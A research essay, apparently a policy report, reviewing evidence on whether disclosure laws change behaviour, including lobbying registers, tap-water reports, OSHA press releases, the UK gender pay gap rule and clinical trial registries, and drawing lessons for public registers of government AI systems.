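GAO audits the register every year, and most filings appear to be well documented. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), auditors drew 101 quarterly reports at random from about 71,500 and asked the lobbyists for evidence. An estimated 94% of reports had documents to support the income or expenses declared, and 80% had them for every lobbyist named. Disclosure was weakest for lobbyists' previous government jobs, which about 22% of reports may have failed to disclose properly. Readers probably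 want to know about those jobs most, since former officials can sell their contacts.

The audits also improved the information in the reports. Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them about possible errors. In a separate sample of 160 reports on political donations, they amended all 14 that had left something out. But nobody asks lobbyists about errors or omissions in the tens of thousands of reports outside the samples.

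The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered and never did, a gap that Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) criticised. Similarly, New York's consumer department checked only employers that had already posted a hiring audit. Congressional officials referred 12,391 missing lobbying reports from 2016 to 2025 to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, all owed by lobbyists or firms already in the system. Lobbyists had filed about 46% of the reports by December 2025. The office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

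### The lobbyists who left the list

In 2007, after a scandal in which the lobbyist Jack Abramoff corrupted officials, Congress tightened lobbying rules. Lobbyists had to report every three months instead of every six and follow new rules on gifts and campaign donations, and they faced heavier penalties for breaches. The number of registered lobbyists then began to fall.

*Erring on the side of shady* (2014), based on interviews by the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, offers an explanation. A lawyer recalled that before the reforms, most advisers told clients to register if in doubt, because registering had no drawbacks. Afterwards registration brought extra duties and risks, so lawyers advised clients in doubt not to register. The US Attorney's Office had admitted, "We have no ability to know if somebody doesn't register."

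The formula for when an organisation publishes, p × F + B > C + L, explains why the reform backfired. Congress raised both the penalty (F) and the cost of complying (C). People who never registered still had almost no chance of being caught (p), so the heavier penalty had little effect on them, while everyone who did register faced the higher cost. Registered lobbyists could also get into trouble for mistakes in paperwork that unregistered lobbyists never filed.

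Other causes are possible, but the Sunlight Foundation's account fits the timing best, although lobbyists and their lawyers have an interest in blaming regulation. President Obama's 2009 executive order kept many registered lobbyists out of government jobs, which gave those who wanted such jobs a reason to deregister. But the Center for Effective Government's *New Report Finds that Lobbyists' Deregistration Peaked in 2008* puts the peak before that order. The recession was at its worst in 2009, after the decline had begun.

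Nearly half of the lobbyists who were registered in 2011 but inactive in 2012 still worked for the same employer, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013), though some of them may have stopped lobbying. *Shadow Lobbyists*, a set of slides on American University's website, describes a random sample from a directory of Washington professionals. Of the 285 lobbyists in the sample, 47.7% were registered and active in 2012, 18.2% were registered but inactive, and 34% were not registered. That fits LaPira's view in *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (2013) that the true amount of lobbying is about double what lobbyists disclose.

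*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studies hidden lobbying by former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering. It compares each firm's declared lobbying revenue before and after such a person arrived. Revenue rose by 10–20%, mostly because of new clients. The firms weren't hiring more registered lobbyists at the same time, so general growth is an unlikely explanation.

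The increase was about as large as the revenue a registered lobbyist of median skill brings in. If the newcomers spent less than a fifth of their time lobbying, they were extraordinarily productive. Otherwise, many were breaking the rule. Clients may also have signed up for the famous name while registered colleagues did the lobbying. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a "policy advisor" in 2004, and its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million the next. He did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

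One part of the 2007 reform seems to have affected people's careers. It barred members of Congress and their senior staff from lobbying jobs for one to two years after leaving, and d'Este and colleagues cite research by Palmer and Schneer finding that such restrictions diverted former members into corporate board seats. But this was a ban, so it is not evidence that disclosure works.

### No entry, no meeting in Brussels

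The EU's Transparency Register relies more on access than on penalties. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, lobbyists must register before they can do certain things, such as meet senior officials. For a company keen to meet a European commissioner, access is probably a stronger incentive than avoiding a small fine. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the official's office only has to check the register before agreeing to a meeting.

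The European Court of Auditors found that the three institutions applied the rule differently and that it covered only certain activities and top-ranking staff. Lobbyists don't have to register to meet anyone below director-general level, which means most staff, according to Belga News Agency's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions*. A company can therefore meet the officials who draft a law without registering, as long as those officials rank below director-general.

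The reward also does little to improve the quality of entries, since a company gets the same meeting whether its entry is careful or sloppy. Quality had been a problem for years. In 2015 LobbyControl, a German watchdog group, found that Google and Novartis held more passes to enter the Parliament than they had declared lobbyists. Goldman Sachs and Honeywell had declared spending less on lobbying than they had paid to lobbying consultancies. The consultancy BearingPoint had reported its whole annual turnover, €552,795,000, as lobbying income. An official comparing that figure with any other entry would have noticed the error, but a campaign group found it first.

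These examples predate the 2021 agreement, but the checks remained weak after it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that the register's secretariat had committed maladministration by failing to carry out meaningful investigations, according to the auditors' press release, reprinted by CDE Almería as *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*. The auditors found that the institutions had few tools for removing anyone from the register except on administrative grounds.

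Spending figures give no sign that companies lobbied less under the stricter register. Companies and trade bodies that each declared at least €1 million a year spent almost €382 million on EU lobbying in 2025, 50% more than in 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. Some of the increase is inflation, and some may come from more honest declarations.

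### Britain's consultants and everyone else

Britain's register dates from 2014 and covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own staff can lobby ministers without appearing on it. Transparency International UK (2024), an anti-corruption group, points out that 18 of 22 registers in an OECD study cover in-house lobbyists. In-house lobbyists make up 83% of registrants in Canada, 91% in Scotland and 95% in Ireland, the three countries for which it gives figures.

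Transparency International has estimated that British regulation captures 4% of lobbying, according to New Statesman's *A Decade of the Lobbying Act* (2024). McKay and Wozniak got a similar number with a different method, comparing the register with ministers' published meeting records for the same four quarters. Under 4% of the outside groups that met ministers were on the register. Only about 29% of the clients on the register appeared in the meeting records, perhaps because much lobbying is by phone and text message, or because the meeting records are incomplete.

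David Cameron, whose government created the register, later showed how little it covered. During the pandemic he messaged ministers and senior officials asking them to support Greensill Capital, the finance company he worked for. Ross writes in *The lobbying industry is still getting away with it* that the registrar's office investigated for five days and concluded that Cameron had broken no rules. The law did not cover him because he was lobbying for his own employer. Many less famous people are in the same position. A University of Exeter study of former special advisers, the political aides whom ministers appoint, found that 163 had gone into corporate lobbying, their most common destination.

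The British law was never meant to change conduct, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on that measure. When a House of Commons committee questioned the outgoing registrar, Harry Rich, the chair described the Act as promoting transparency rather than regulating lobbying.

### Ireland's returns

Ireland's lobbying law took effect in September 2015, and its enforcement provisions followed in January 2017, according to the Standards in Public Office Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015*. It covers companies, charities and interest groups as well as consultants, and their returns name the officials they contacted. Feeney and Hogan scored the Irish and British laws on an index that rates the text of lobbying rules and found the Irish one only slightly more transparent. The British register misses much of the lobbying that takes place, so such indexes are a poor guide to coverage.

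The returns reveal details that outsiders would have struggled to guess. In 2017, 111 of them mentioned a bill to restrict alcohol advertising. McMahon (2018), in *Here are Ireland's most active business lobbyists*, found that the groups lobbying for the drinks industry included DAA, an airport operator, as well as Heineken's Irish arm.

A later analysis covered 511 entries on tobacco and vaping, filed by 39 lobbyists between 2016 and 2024. Health groups made only about a third as many submissions as the industry, according to the Irish Examiner's *Tobacco and vaping industries lobbying Irish politicians at 'chilling' rate*. The researchers called the industry's rate of lobbying "chilling". Eight years of public returns evidently didn't stop the industry from lobbying, though nobody knows how much it would have lobbied without a public register.

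### Who actually looks

Lobbying registers are meant to let the public watch lobbyists, but they also help some lobbyists monitor each other. Crepaz (2020), in *To inform, strategise, collaborate, or compete*, surveyed more than 300 Irish interest groups and found that a small but well-defined minority routinely used the register in their own campaigns. A group's type and resources helped explain whether it did.

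Officials also consult lobbying registers, though rarely. Fitzpatrick and Coen (2025) surveyed 417 Irish and French politicians and civil servants for *How do policy-makers engage with lobbying registers?* Most had consulted their national register, but about 61% of these users did so only once or twice a year. Some 27% had used it to find out about a group that had contacted them. A few had checked whether lobbyists' returns accurately described meetings with them. The response rates were 12% in Ireland and 6% in France, and officials who care about the register were probably more likely to answer, so actual use may be lower.

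In Fitzpatrick and Coen's survey, French officials said they were less willing than Irish ones to deal with a group that had broken the lobbying rules, even if it had useful information. If they act on this, French officials punish rule-breakers without a regulator. But Fitzpatrick and Coen didn't observe whether officials had refused anyone a meeting.

Crepaz noted in 2024 that researchers knew little about what citizens think of interest groups after a law makes lobbying visible.

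### Why nobody knows whether lobbying changed

None of this research shows that a register made an organisation lobby more honestly or changed a government's decision. Registers may not have these effects, but if they did, the effects would be hard to detect.

Nobody systematically counts lobbying before a register exists, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. Ireland's tobacco entries, for example, start in 2016 because its register opened only in 2015. Once a register exists, a falling number can mean either less lobbying or more hiding, and the American evidence suggests that hiding is common. Researchers got around this by looking for other traces of unregistered people's work, such as a firm's revenue.

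Timing is the other difficulty, because governments tend to pass lobbying laws after scandals. Suppose a country has two lobbying scandals in a typical year, then six in one unlucky year, and passes a register law that December. It will probably have fewer than six the next year even if the law does nothing. A scandal also makes officials more careful for a while and may prompt other reforms. The 2007 American reform combined disclosure with gift rules and job bans, so any improvement in conduct would have been hard to credit to disclosure alone.

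### What the lists are still good for

A register can be useful even if it deters no one. Campaigners and journalists use the EU data to argue about who has influence. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, publicised an analysis of meetings with commissioners' advisers. In it, individual companies accounted for 40% of the meetings, trade associations for 29%, and charities and campaign groups for 16%, down from 22% in the previous Commission. Critics can use those figures to demand more balanced access, which would be difficult if every meeting were secret.

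Even incomplete data can help expose what is missing. D'Este and colleagues found the effect of unregistered lobbyists in the revenue that firms had declared under the disclosure law, and McKay and Wozniak found the gap in the British register by matching it against ministers' diaries. Both studies needed records that somebody had a duty to publish. The benefit is modest and depends on people having time to analyse the records. The Irish tobacco data was on a public website for years before anyone analysed it.

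### What carries over to AI

The American 20% rule has the same weakness as the "principal basis" test that helps decide whether a federal AI use is high-impact. In both cases, whoever would have to meet the extra requirements decides whether they apply, using facts that outsiders can't see.

The 2007 reform suggests that if a government adds duties for registered AI systems without looking for unregistered ones, some organisations will take systems off the register and keep using them. US agencies that relabelled AI uses as not high-impact around the April 2026 deadline may have done something similar, although some of the relabelling was probably correct.

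The EU's reward for registering is much harder to copy, because it relies on the lobbyist needing something that an official can withhold. A benefits office that wants to run a fraud model on its own computers needs nobody's consent unless a rule requires registration before launch. Governments could look for cases where the office does depend on someone. If the model needs income records from the tax authority, the authority could refuse to share them until the model is registered. But the office might still get the records informally from a junior official who never checks the register, as can happen in Brussels.

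Officials named in lobbying returns sometimes read the entries, and have a reason to make sure their own are accurate. A claimant whom a fraud model has flagged would have the same reason to check the model's entry, but only if the office tells her that a model was involved.

AI registers should be easier to police than lobbying registers in one respect, because software leaves invoices, contracts, access logs and code, while a private conversation may leave no record. An auditor could compare a department's payments to AI suppliers with its register entries, much as McKay and Wozniak compared ministers' meetings with the list of lobbyists. The comparison would miss free tools and models built by staff, but it wouldn't depend on the department's own view of which systems belong on the register.

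## Which other disclosure laws changed conduct, and by how much?

Other disclosure laws are easier to judge than lobbying registers because they cover things governments were already counting, such as bacteria in tap water and accidents in mines. Economists have estimated the effects of several of these laws, and some are large. The effects of two celebrated successes, a pollution inventory and a set of restaurant grades, are much less certain.

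Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which takes the change among organisations under the rule and subtracts the change among similar organisations outside it.

### Tap water

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to tell customers each year which contaminants they found and which legal limits they broke. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to every household, while smaller ones can display a copy and provide it on request, as Bennear and Olmstead explain in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Their full study, *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), used this difference to compare 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, large suppliers there had broken a standard about once every two years. Mailing the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

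In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) tested whether the result from one state held nationally, using data on 46,900 suppliers. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish their report, for example in a local newspaper, and smaller ones did not. The researchers paired each supplier above that line with a similar one below it, in the same region and with the same type of ownership and water source. After the rule, health violations fell by 23 a year per 1,000 suppliers among the larger suppliers and rose by about 16 among the smaller ones, a difference of 39. The suppliers that had to publish averaged 119 violations per 1,000, so the rule cut their violations by about a third.

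The effect was as strong in 2001, when the data end, as in 1998, the first year the reports covered. Fung, Graham and Weil had expected it to fade, because suppliers gain little from disclosure and few citizens' groups press them about water. Four years of steady improvement is decent evidence against their prediction, at least for water.

It is unclear why the suppliers improved. Customers can't switch to another water company, and they drink so little of their tap water that buying bottled water barely reduces a supplier's income. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought the most likely cause was political pressure from annoyed customers. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from their own reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

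Baker and colleagues changed their minds after seeing the national data. Suppliers responded about equally whatever the income, race or politics of the counties they served, and the extra duties to mail the report or post it online had no consistent effect. They therefore think that having to report each year led operators to learn how to prevent violations. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, without data on what any supplier did inside its plant. Fear of embarrassment would produce the same pattern, because managers in rich and poor towns alike can dread a bad report. Both explanations are disciplining effects that don't require many people to read the reports.

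The reports weren't very good. The Transparency Policy Project judged that they had improved little over time in scope, quality or use, and NRDC's *EPA’s New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a ‘Mixed Bag’* criticises even the revised rules for not explicitly banning misleading statements. A mediocre report may have been enough to change suppliers' conduct because the state already had the violations on file, so a supplier that left one out risked getting caught.

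The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers could no longer detect an effect when they dropped suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed for differences in size among the rest. Larger suppliers, with more staff and money, may account for much of the improvement. Second, suppliers take their own water samples, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some timed or chose their samples to avoid finding a violation. Baker and colleagues could test for only one kind of manipulation. Extra disinfectant kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could avoid an alarming bacterial violation by risking a more obscure one for by-products. Violations of the by-product limits did not rise.

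### Mine accidents in company accounts

Unlike the water reports, which gave customers new information, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made some American mine owners repeat information that was already public. The act, a financial reform, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports.

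Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines belonging to SEC-registered companies with other mines. In a 2016 version of their study, safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the registered companies' mines. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises a later version covering 151 registered owners, in which citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Counting citations per hour matters because fewer inspections would otherwise look like an improvement in safety.

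The researchers attribute this to investors starting to notice. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the same study, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $7.8 million. Labour productivity also fell at these mines, which makes a purely cosmetic response less likely, since better paperwork alone probably wouldn't reduce output per worker.

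However, registered companies differ from other mine owners and are probably larger on average. If inspectors or journalists began watching them more closely after 2010 for some other reason, any resulting change would be counted as an effect of the disclosure rule. The estimated effect is only 11%, so this could account for a meaningful share of it.

The effect seems to have depended on where the information appeared. A benefits office's register entry may go unread on a government website, but the same facts may alarm someone if they appear in the annual accounts that a parliamentary committee examines. Nobody has tested this with AI.

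### One press release and 210 inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers whose fines reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It did not make the cutoffs public.

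OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about a $41,000 fine than a $39,000 one, although the employers fined were much alike. Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used this near-experiment in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to examine what happened afterwards at nearby workplaces in the same industry. His method, regression discontinuity, works if nothing else changes sharply at the cutoff for publicity, and employers who didn't know about the cutoff couldn't negotiate their fines to just below it.

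After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, or about 1.7 fewer at each. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible at 50 kilometres. By comparison, research cited in Johnson's 2017 working paper found that an ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Serious accidents, which are harder to hide than violations such as a missing guardrail, also fell.

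Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. This often-quoted figure is rough, since the 2017 draft put it at "at least 40", though even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. The story is third-hand, but one of Johnson's examples makes the fear understandable. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there.

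*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak, which suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Johnson (2022) also reports larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers. These are examples of the action cycle, but claimants whose payments a benefits office has stopped rarely have anything like a union.

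OSHA's press releases also differ from an algorithm register because the regulator writes them, describing faults its inspectors found. The employer can't choose vague wording or decide whether it is covered.

The weakness of press releases is that officials can stop issuing them. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) reported that OSHA had published none since 16 January 2025, just before the change of president. By August 2026 it was issuing them again, according to OSHA's *News Releases*, including one that month about a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer facing $496,000 in fines. But the releases depend on large penalties, and there are fewer of those. *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations. If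 Johnson is right, this may have made even workplaces that OSHA would never have visited more dangerous.

### How the British pay gap narrowed

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay, along with similar figures for bonuses and the share of women at each pay level. The equality regulator can seek court orders and unlimited fines against an employer that doesn't publish, but there is no penalty for a large gap.

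Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared employees of firms that had 250 to 300 staff with employees of firms that had 200 to 249. They used each firm's size in 2015, before the government announced its plans, so a firm couldn't change groups by shrinking. The pay data came from a national survey that employers must answer by law, rather than from the figures firms publish about themselves.

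The gender pay gap narrowed by 19% in the firms that had to publish, entirely because men's pay grew more slowly. Before the rule, men in these firms earned about £16 an hour and women about £2.58 less. Men's pay ended up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 46p an hour, while women's pay didn't measurably change. The researchers attribute the slowdown to smaller bonuses and fewer promotions for men, and found no sign that men's pay actually fell.

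Whether the law succeeded depends on its purpose. Employers responded and the published number improved, but the average woman had no more money than before. An AI rule could easily have a similar result. If a benefits office must publish how much more often its fraud model wrongly flags immigrants than other people, it can close the gap by wrongly flagging more people who aren't immigrants.

The estimate covers people who stayed with the same employer. When the researchers included people who joined or left, the effect shrank and could have been due to chance. The sample is modest, about 25,000 people over nine years, and the estimates became noisier during the pandemic. The UK government's five-year review of the law cites two estimates, 14% and 19%, but these aren't independent confirmation because they come from two earlier studies that the same researchers later merged into this one.

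The duty to publish may have had an effect for two reasons. First, most employers had never calculated their gender pay gap. In a survey of 855 private and non-profit firms before the rule, only a third had ever done so and 3% had made the figure public. Second, the published figures attracted attention, and newspapers named the worst employers each spring. In polls, firms with larger gaps had worse reputations among women and among workers. Firms that had spent more on advertising, which presumably care more about their image, seem to have narrowed their gaps the most. The researchers reasonably call this evidence suggestive.

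The effect shows up only in comparison with firms that didn't have to publish. In the published figures, the typical gap was 12% in the first year and between 12% and 13% afterwards. Those figures also cover employers of every size above the threshold, not just the ones near it.

Lawmakers apparently wanted employers to do more than publish their gender pay gaps. Donaldson's *Employment Rights Bill to force UK firms to publish gender pay gap, action plans* describes a bill that would require large employers to state both the size of their gaps and what they intend to do about them.

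### Toxic chemicals, reported by the factory

Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory, perhaps the most famous disclosure law, has required factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. Reported releases fell steeply during the first decade, and supporters credited the publicity.

They may have been partly right, but the trend can't prove it. Factories supply the numbers, and often estimate them instead of measuring. A factory can also cut its reported releases by relabelling. If it gets rid of 100 tonnes of solvent a year and starts to describe 40 tonnes as recycling, its reported releases fall by 40% although the same amount of solvent leaves the building. Factories also had other reasons to cut emissions, because other pollution rules tightened during these years, notably the clean air law that Congress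 strengthened in 1990.

A comparison group would help to separate these causes, but all large factories in the covered industries came under the law at the same time. There is also no baseline from before the law, because the inventory's first reports were the first national count.

Newer evidence on greenhouse gases is better. Yang, Muller and Liang's *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* studies a programme that since 2010 has required American facilities emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions. Power plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of output by 7% relative to plants that didn't, though their total emissions could still have risen. A company with plants on both sides of the threshold could also shift its dirtier generation to the plants that don't report. Still, 7% is a plausible guess at how much publicity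 alone can reduce pollution, and it is far below the fall that people used to credit to the Toxics Release Inventory.

### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners began to care about hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The hospital result became a standard argument for disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates that researchers identified.

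In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) set out to build on the Los Angeles result with a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. While planning it, they found that food poisoning admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They wondered why a fall had been so easy to detect in Los Angeles. The original study covered 1995 to 1999, so they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009.

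The longer record shows that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California, peaked in 1994 and then receded, while the north largely escaped. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from an unusual high before the first grade was posted, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole of California made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

In the most telling test, a placebo, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same "effect". Between 1995 and 1999, food poisoning admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. The original analysis had also wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, which made the error worse.

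Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They said admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to northern and central California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of the grades may have spilled over into neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the spillover would have had to reach ten counties covering 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have started in Los Angeles and spread slowly, but admissions dropped everywhere at once. The drop also had an obvious regional cause, since investigators had traced much of the outbreak to one large egg ranch and the state had tightened its egg rules.

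Ho and his co-authors clearly have the stronger argument. Grades may still prevent some food poisoning, but the Los Angeles data can't show it. Ho's team did not retest the other two findings, on inspection scores and on diners, so these still stand. However, the Transparency Policy Project notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of inconsistent inspectors in New York, so a rising score may partly reflect more generous inspection.

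An algorithm register that follows a scandal, as the Dutch one did, invites the same mistake.

### Naming the outcome before the trial

Medical research comes closest to making registration a condition of launch. Researchers testing a treatment on people are supposed to enter the trial in a public registry and name the main outcome they will measure. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. US law requires the trials it covers to be registered there within 21 days of the first patient enrolling, long before anyone knows the results.

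Suppose a company tests a heart drug that does nothing. It plans to count deaths, but it also records 19 other things, from blood pressure to days in hospital. Under the usual statistical standard, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck alone. If the 20 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Without a registry, the company can publish the outcome that came out positive by chance as if it had been the trial's main outcome. If the registry lists deaths as the main outcome, anyone can see the switch, and the chance of a false positive on that outcome is back to 5%.

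This differs from the other disclosure laws because the entry commits the researcher to something. An algorithm register could do the same by requiring the benefits office to state, before launch, that it would withdraw the fraud model if more than one in ten of its flags proved wrong. Registers mostly require only a description, which later events cannot contradict.

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers 55 large US government-funded trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered outcomes in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

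Less outcome switching probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%. But the study compares two periods and has no group of unregistered trials after 2000, so it can't separate the effect of registration from other changes. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the decades, leaving less for a new drug to add. Earlier researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether newer trials more often compared a drug with a rival treatment instead of a placebo, which could also have explained the fall, and found no such shift.

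Registration hasn't ended the misreporting either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined major late-stage trials in leading journals and found that 74% had at least one discrepancy between the registry and journal results. Some of these may be trivial, but people will only find a discrepancy if they compare the two.

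### Results that never arrive

Since 2007 US law has also required many trials to post their results in the registry, generally within a year of collecting the main data. Because the duty is clear and the registry records completion dates, a computer can list the trials that miss the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) did roughly that in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Of the 4,209 trials that were due, 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them either on time or late. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, could fine those responsible for late or missing results but had not done so.

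Other groups of trials reported far more or far less:

| Trials | Why the sponsor might post results | Share with results posted |
|---|---|---|
| Trials run by 30 British universities, October 2020 | Almost none came under the US law | About 10% |
| Trials due under the US law, as DeVito and colleagues counted them | A legal duty that nobody enforced with fines | 64% |
| Trials behind new psychiatric and neurological drugs, after the 2007 law | The same duty, on a company that wanted FDA approval | 100% |

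The British figure comes from *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021), which counted only four trials as covered by the US law. The true number is higher because a court had just ruled that the law also covers trials from 2007 to 2017. The figure for new drugs comes from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. Before the law, only 10% of trials of new drugs had posted results.

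The differences in the table may reflect incentives, with a law having some effect even without fines and a licence having the most. But drug companies also have staff whose job is to file such documents, which university researchers often lack. The last row covers only 41 trials, all for drugs that won approval.

The same small study has the best evidence that posting results changed how companies behave. Before the law, companies left 10 of 29 unfavourable trials unpublished and published another seven with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, they published all six unfavourable trials, one of them with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few for the exact proportion to mean much, but a bad result is harder to hide when the numbers are already public. The share of trials that were favourable rose from 71% before the law to 85% after it, whereas Kaplan and Irvin found that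 favourable trials became rarer for heart treatments. These findings are compatible because a drug normally needs favourable trials to win approval.

*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), on brain cancer research, notes that many trials still report results late or never, although the FDA has had a rule allowing fines since 2016. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites evidence that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid starting the deadline for reporting results. American immigration officers may have benefited similarly when they moved a working licence-plate reader back to the "pilot" stage, whatever their reason.

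By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) explains that the legal duty does not apply to most of them, including early safety trials and studies that only observe patients.

### What AI rules are missing

Researchers could measure these effects because each law, at its best, had an outcome that meant the same thing everywhere, such as whether a water sample exceeded the limit for bacteria. AI registers have no comparable measure. Two benefits offices can both report that they tested their fraud model for bias, even if one ran a thorough audit and the other briefly checked a spreadsheet. New York's impact ratio comes closest to a common measure, but many of the published ratios are unreliable because data on applicants' race and sex are missing.

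The authorities also knew who had to report. States keep lists of water suppliers, British employers must publish their pay gap if they have enough staff, and the start dates and sponsors of clinical trials are on record. A researcher who finds a report missing therefore knows that somebody has broken the rule, but a missing entry in an AI register usually doesn't prove this, because organisations classify their own systems.

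In the stronger studies, the outcome data also came from a source other than the disclosure itself. Mine inspectors wrote the citations and OSHA's inspectors counted the violations. Water is a partial exception because suppliers take their own samples. Trends in the Toxics Release Inventory are much harder to believe because the facilities under scrutiny supply the figures. AI inventories mostly have the same problem.

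Britain's first phase of algorithmic transparency also covered too few bodies, only 17, to detect an effect like that of the American water reports. If those bodies had problems as often as the American water suppliers, they would have about two a year in total. A rule that worked as well as the water reports would prevent less than one of those a year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting the effect of the water reports took data on tens of thousands of suppliers.

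A government could still borrow from these cases to test whether registers change conduct. It could measure the share of stopped benefit payments that tribunals restore on appeal, which the benefits office doesn't control. A country with several hundred local benefits offices could require those with more than 10,000 claims a year to register their models before the others, then compare tribunal decisions for offices above and below that threshold. The government would already know which offices exist and how many claims each one handles, so it would not have to rely on the offices' own account of their models.

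## Do managers decide differently when a regulator holds them personally responsible?

The disclosure laws with measurable effects put pressure on organisations, while British financial regulation also puts it on individuals. Since 2016 banks have had to name a senior manager for each important part of their business, and regulators can fine that person or ban them from the industry. Managers and firms mostly report that the rules have improved behaviour, and many describe clearer responsibilities and better records. There is much less evidence that managers now make different decisions.

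### Why Britain began naming bankers

Few senior bankers faced personal consequences for the failures behind the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that many had protected themselves by not finding out what their staff were doing. Others argued that decisions were made collectively, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this argument the "Murder on the Orient Express Defence", according to *Banking on cultural change* (2023), an article on Ireland's later version of the British rules.

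Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which two regulators run. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and expanded to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

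Suppose a bank appoints a chief operating officer who will be responsible for its technology, including an AI model that sets customers' credit limits. PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes what happens:

1. The bank checks that she is fit for the job, and a regulator must approve her before she starts.
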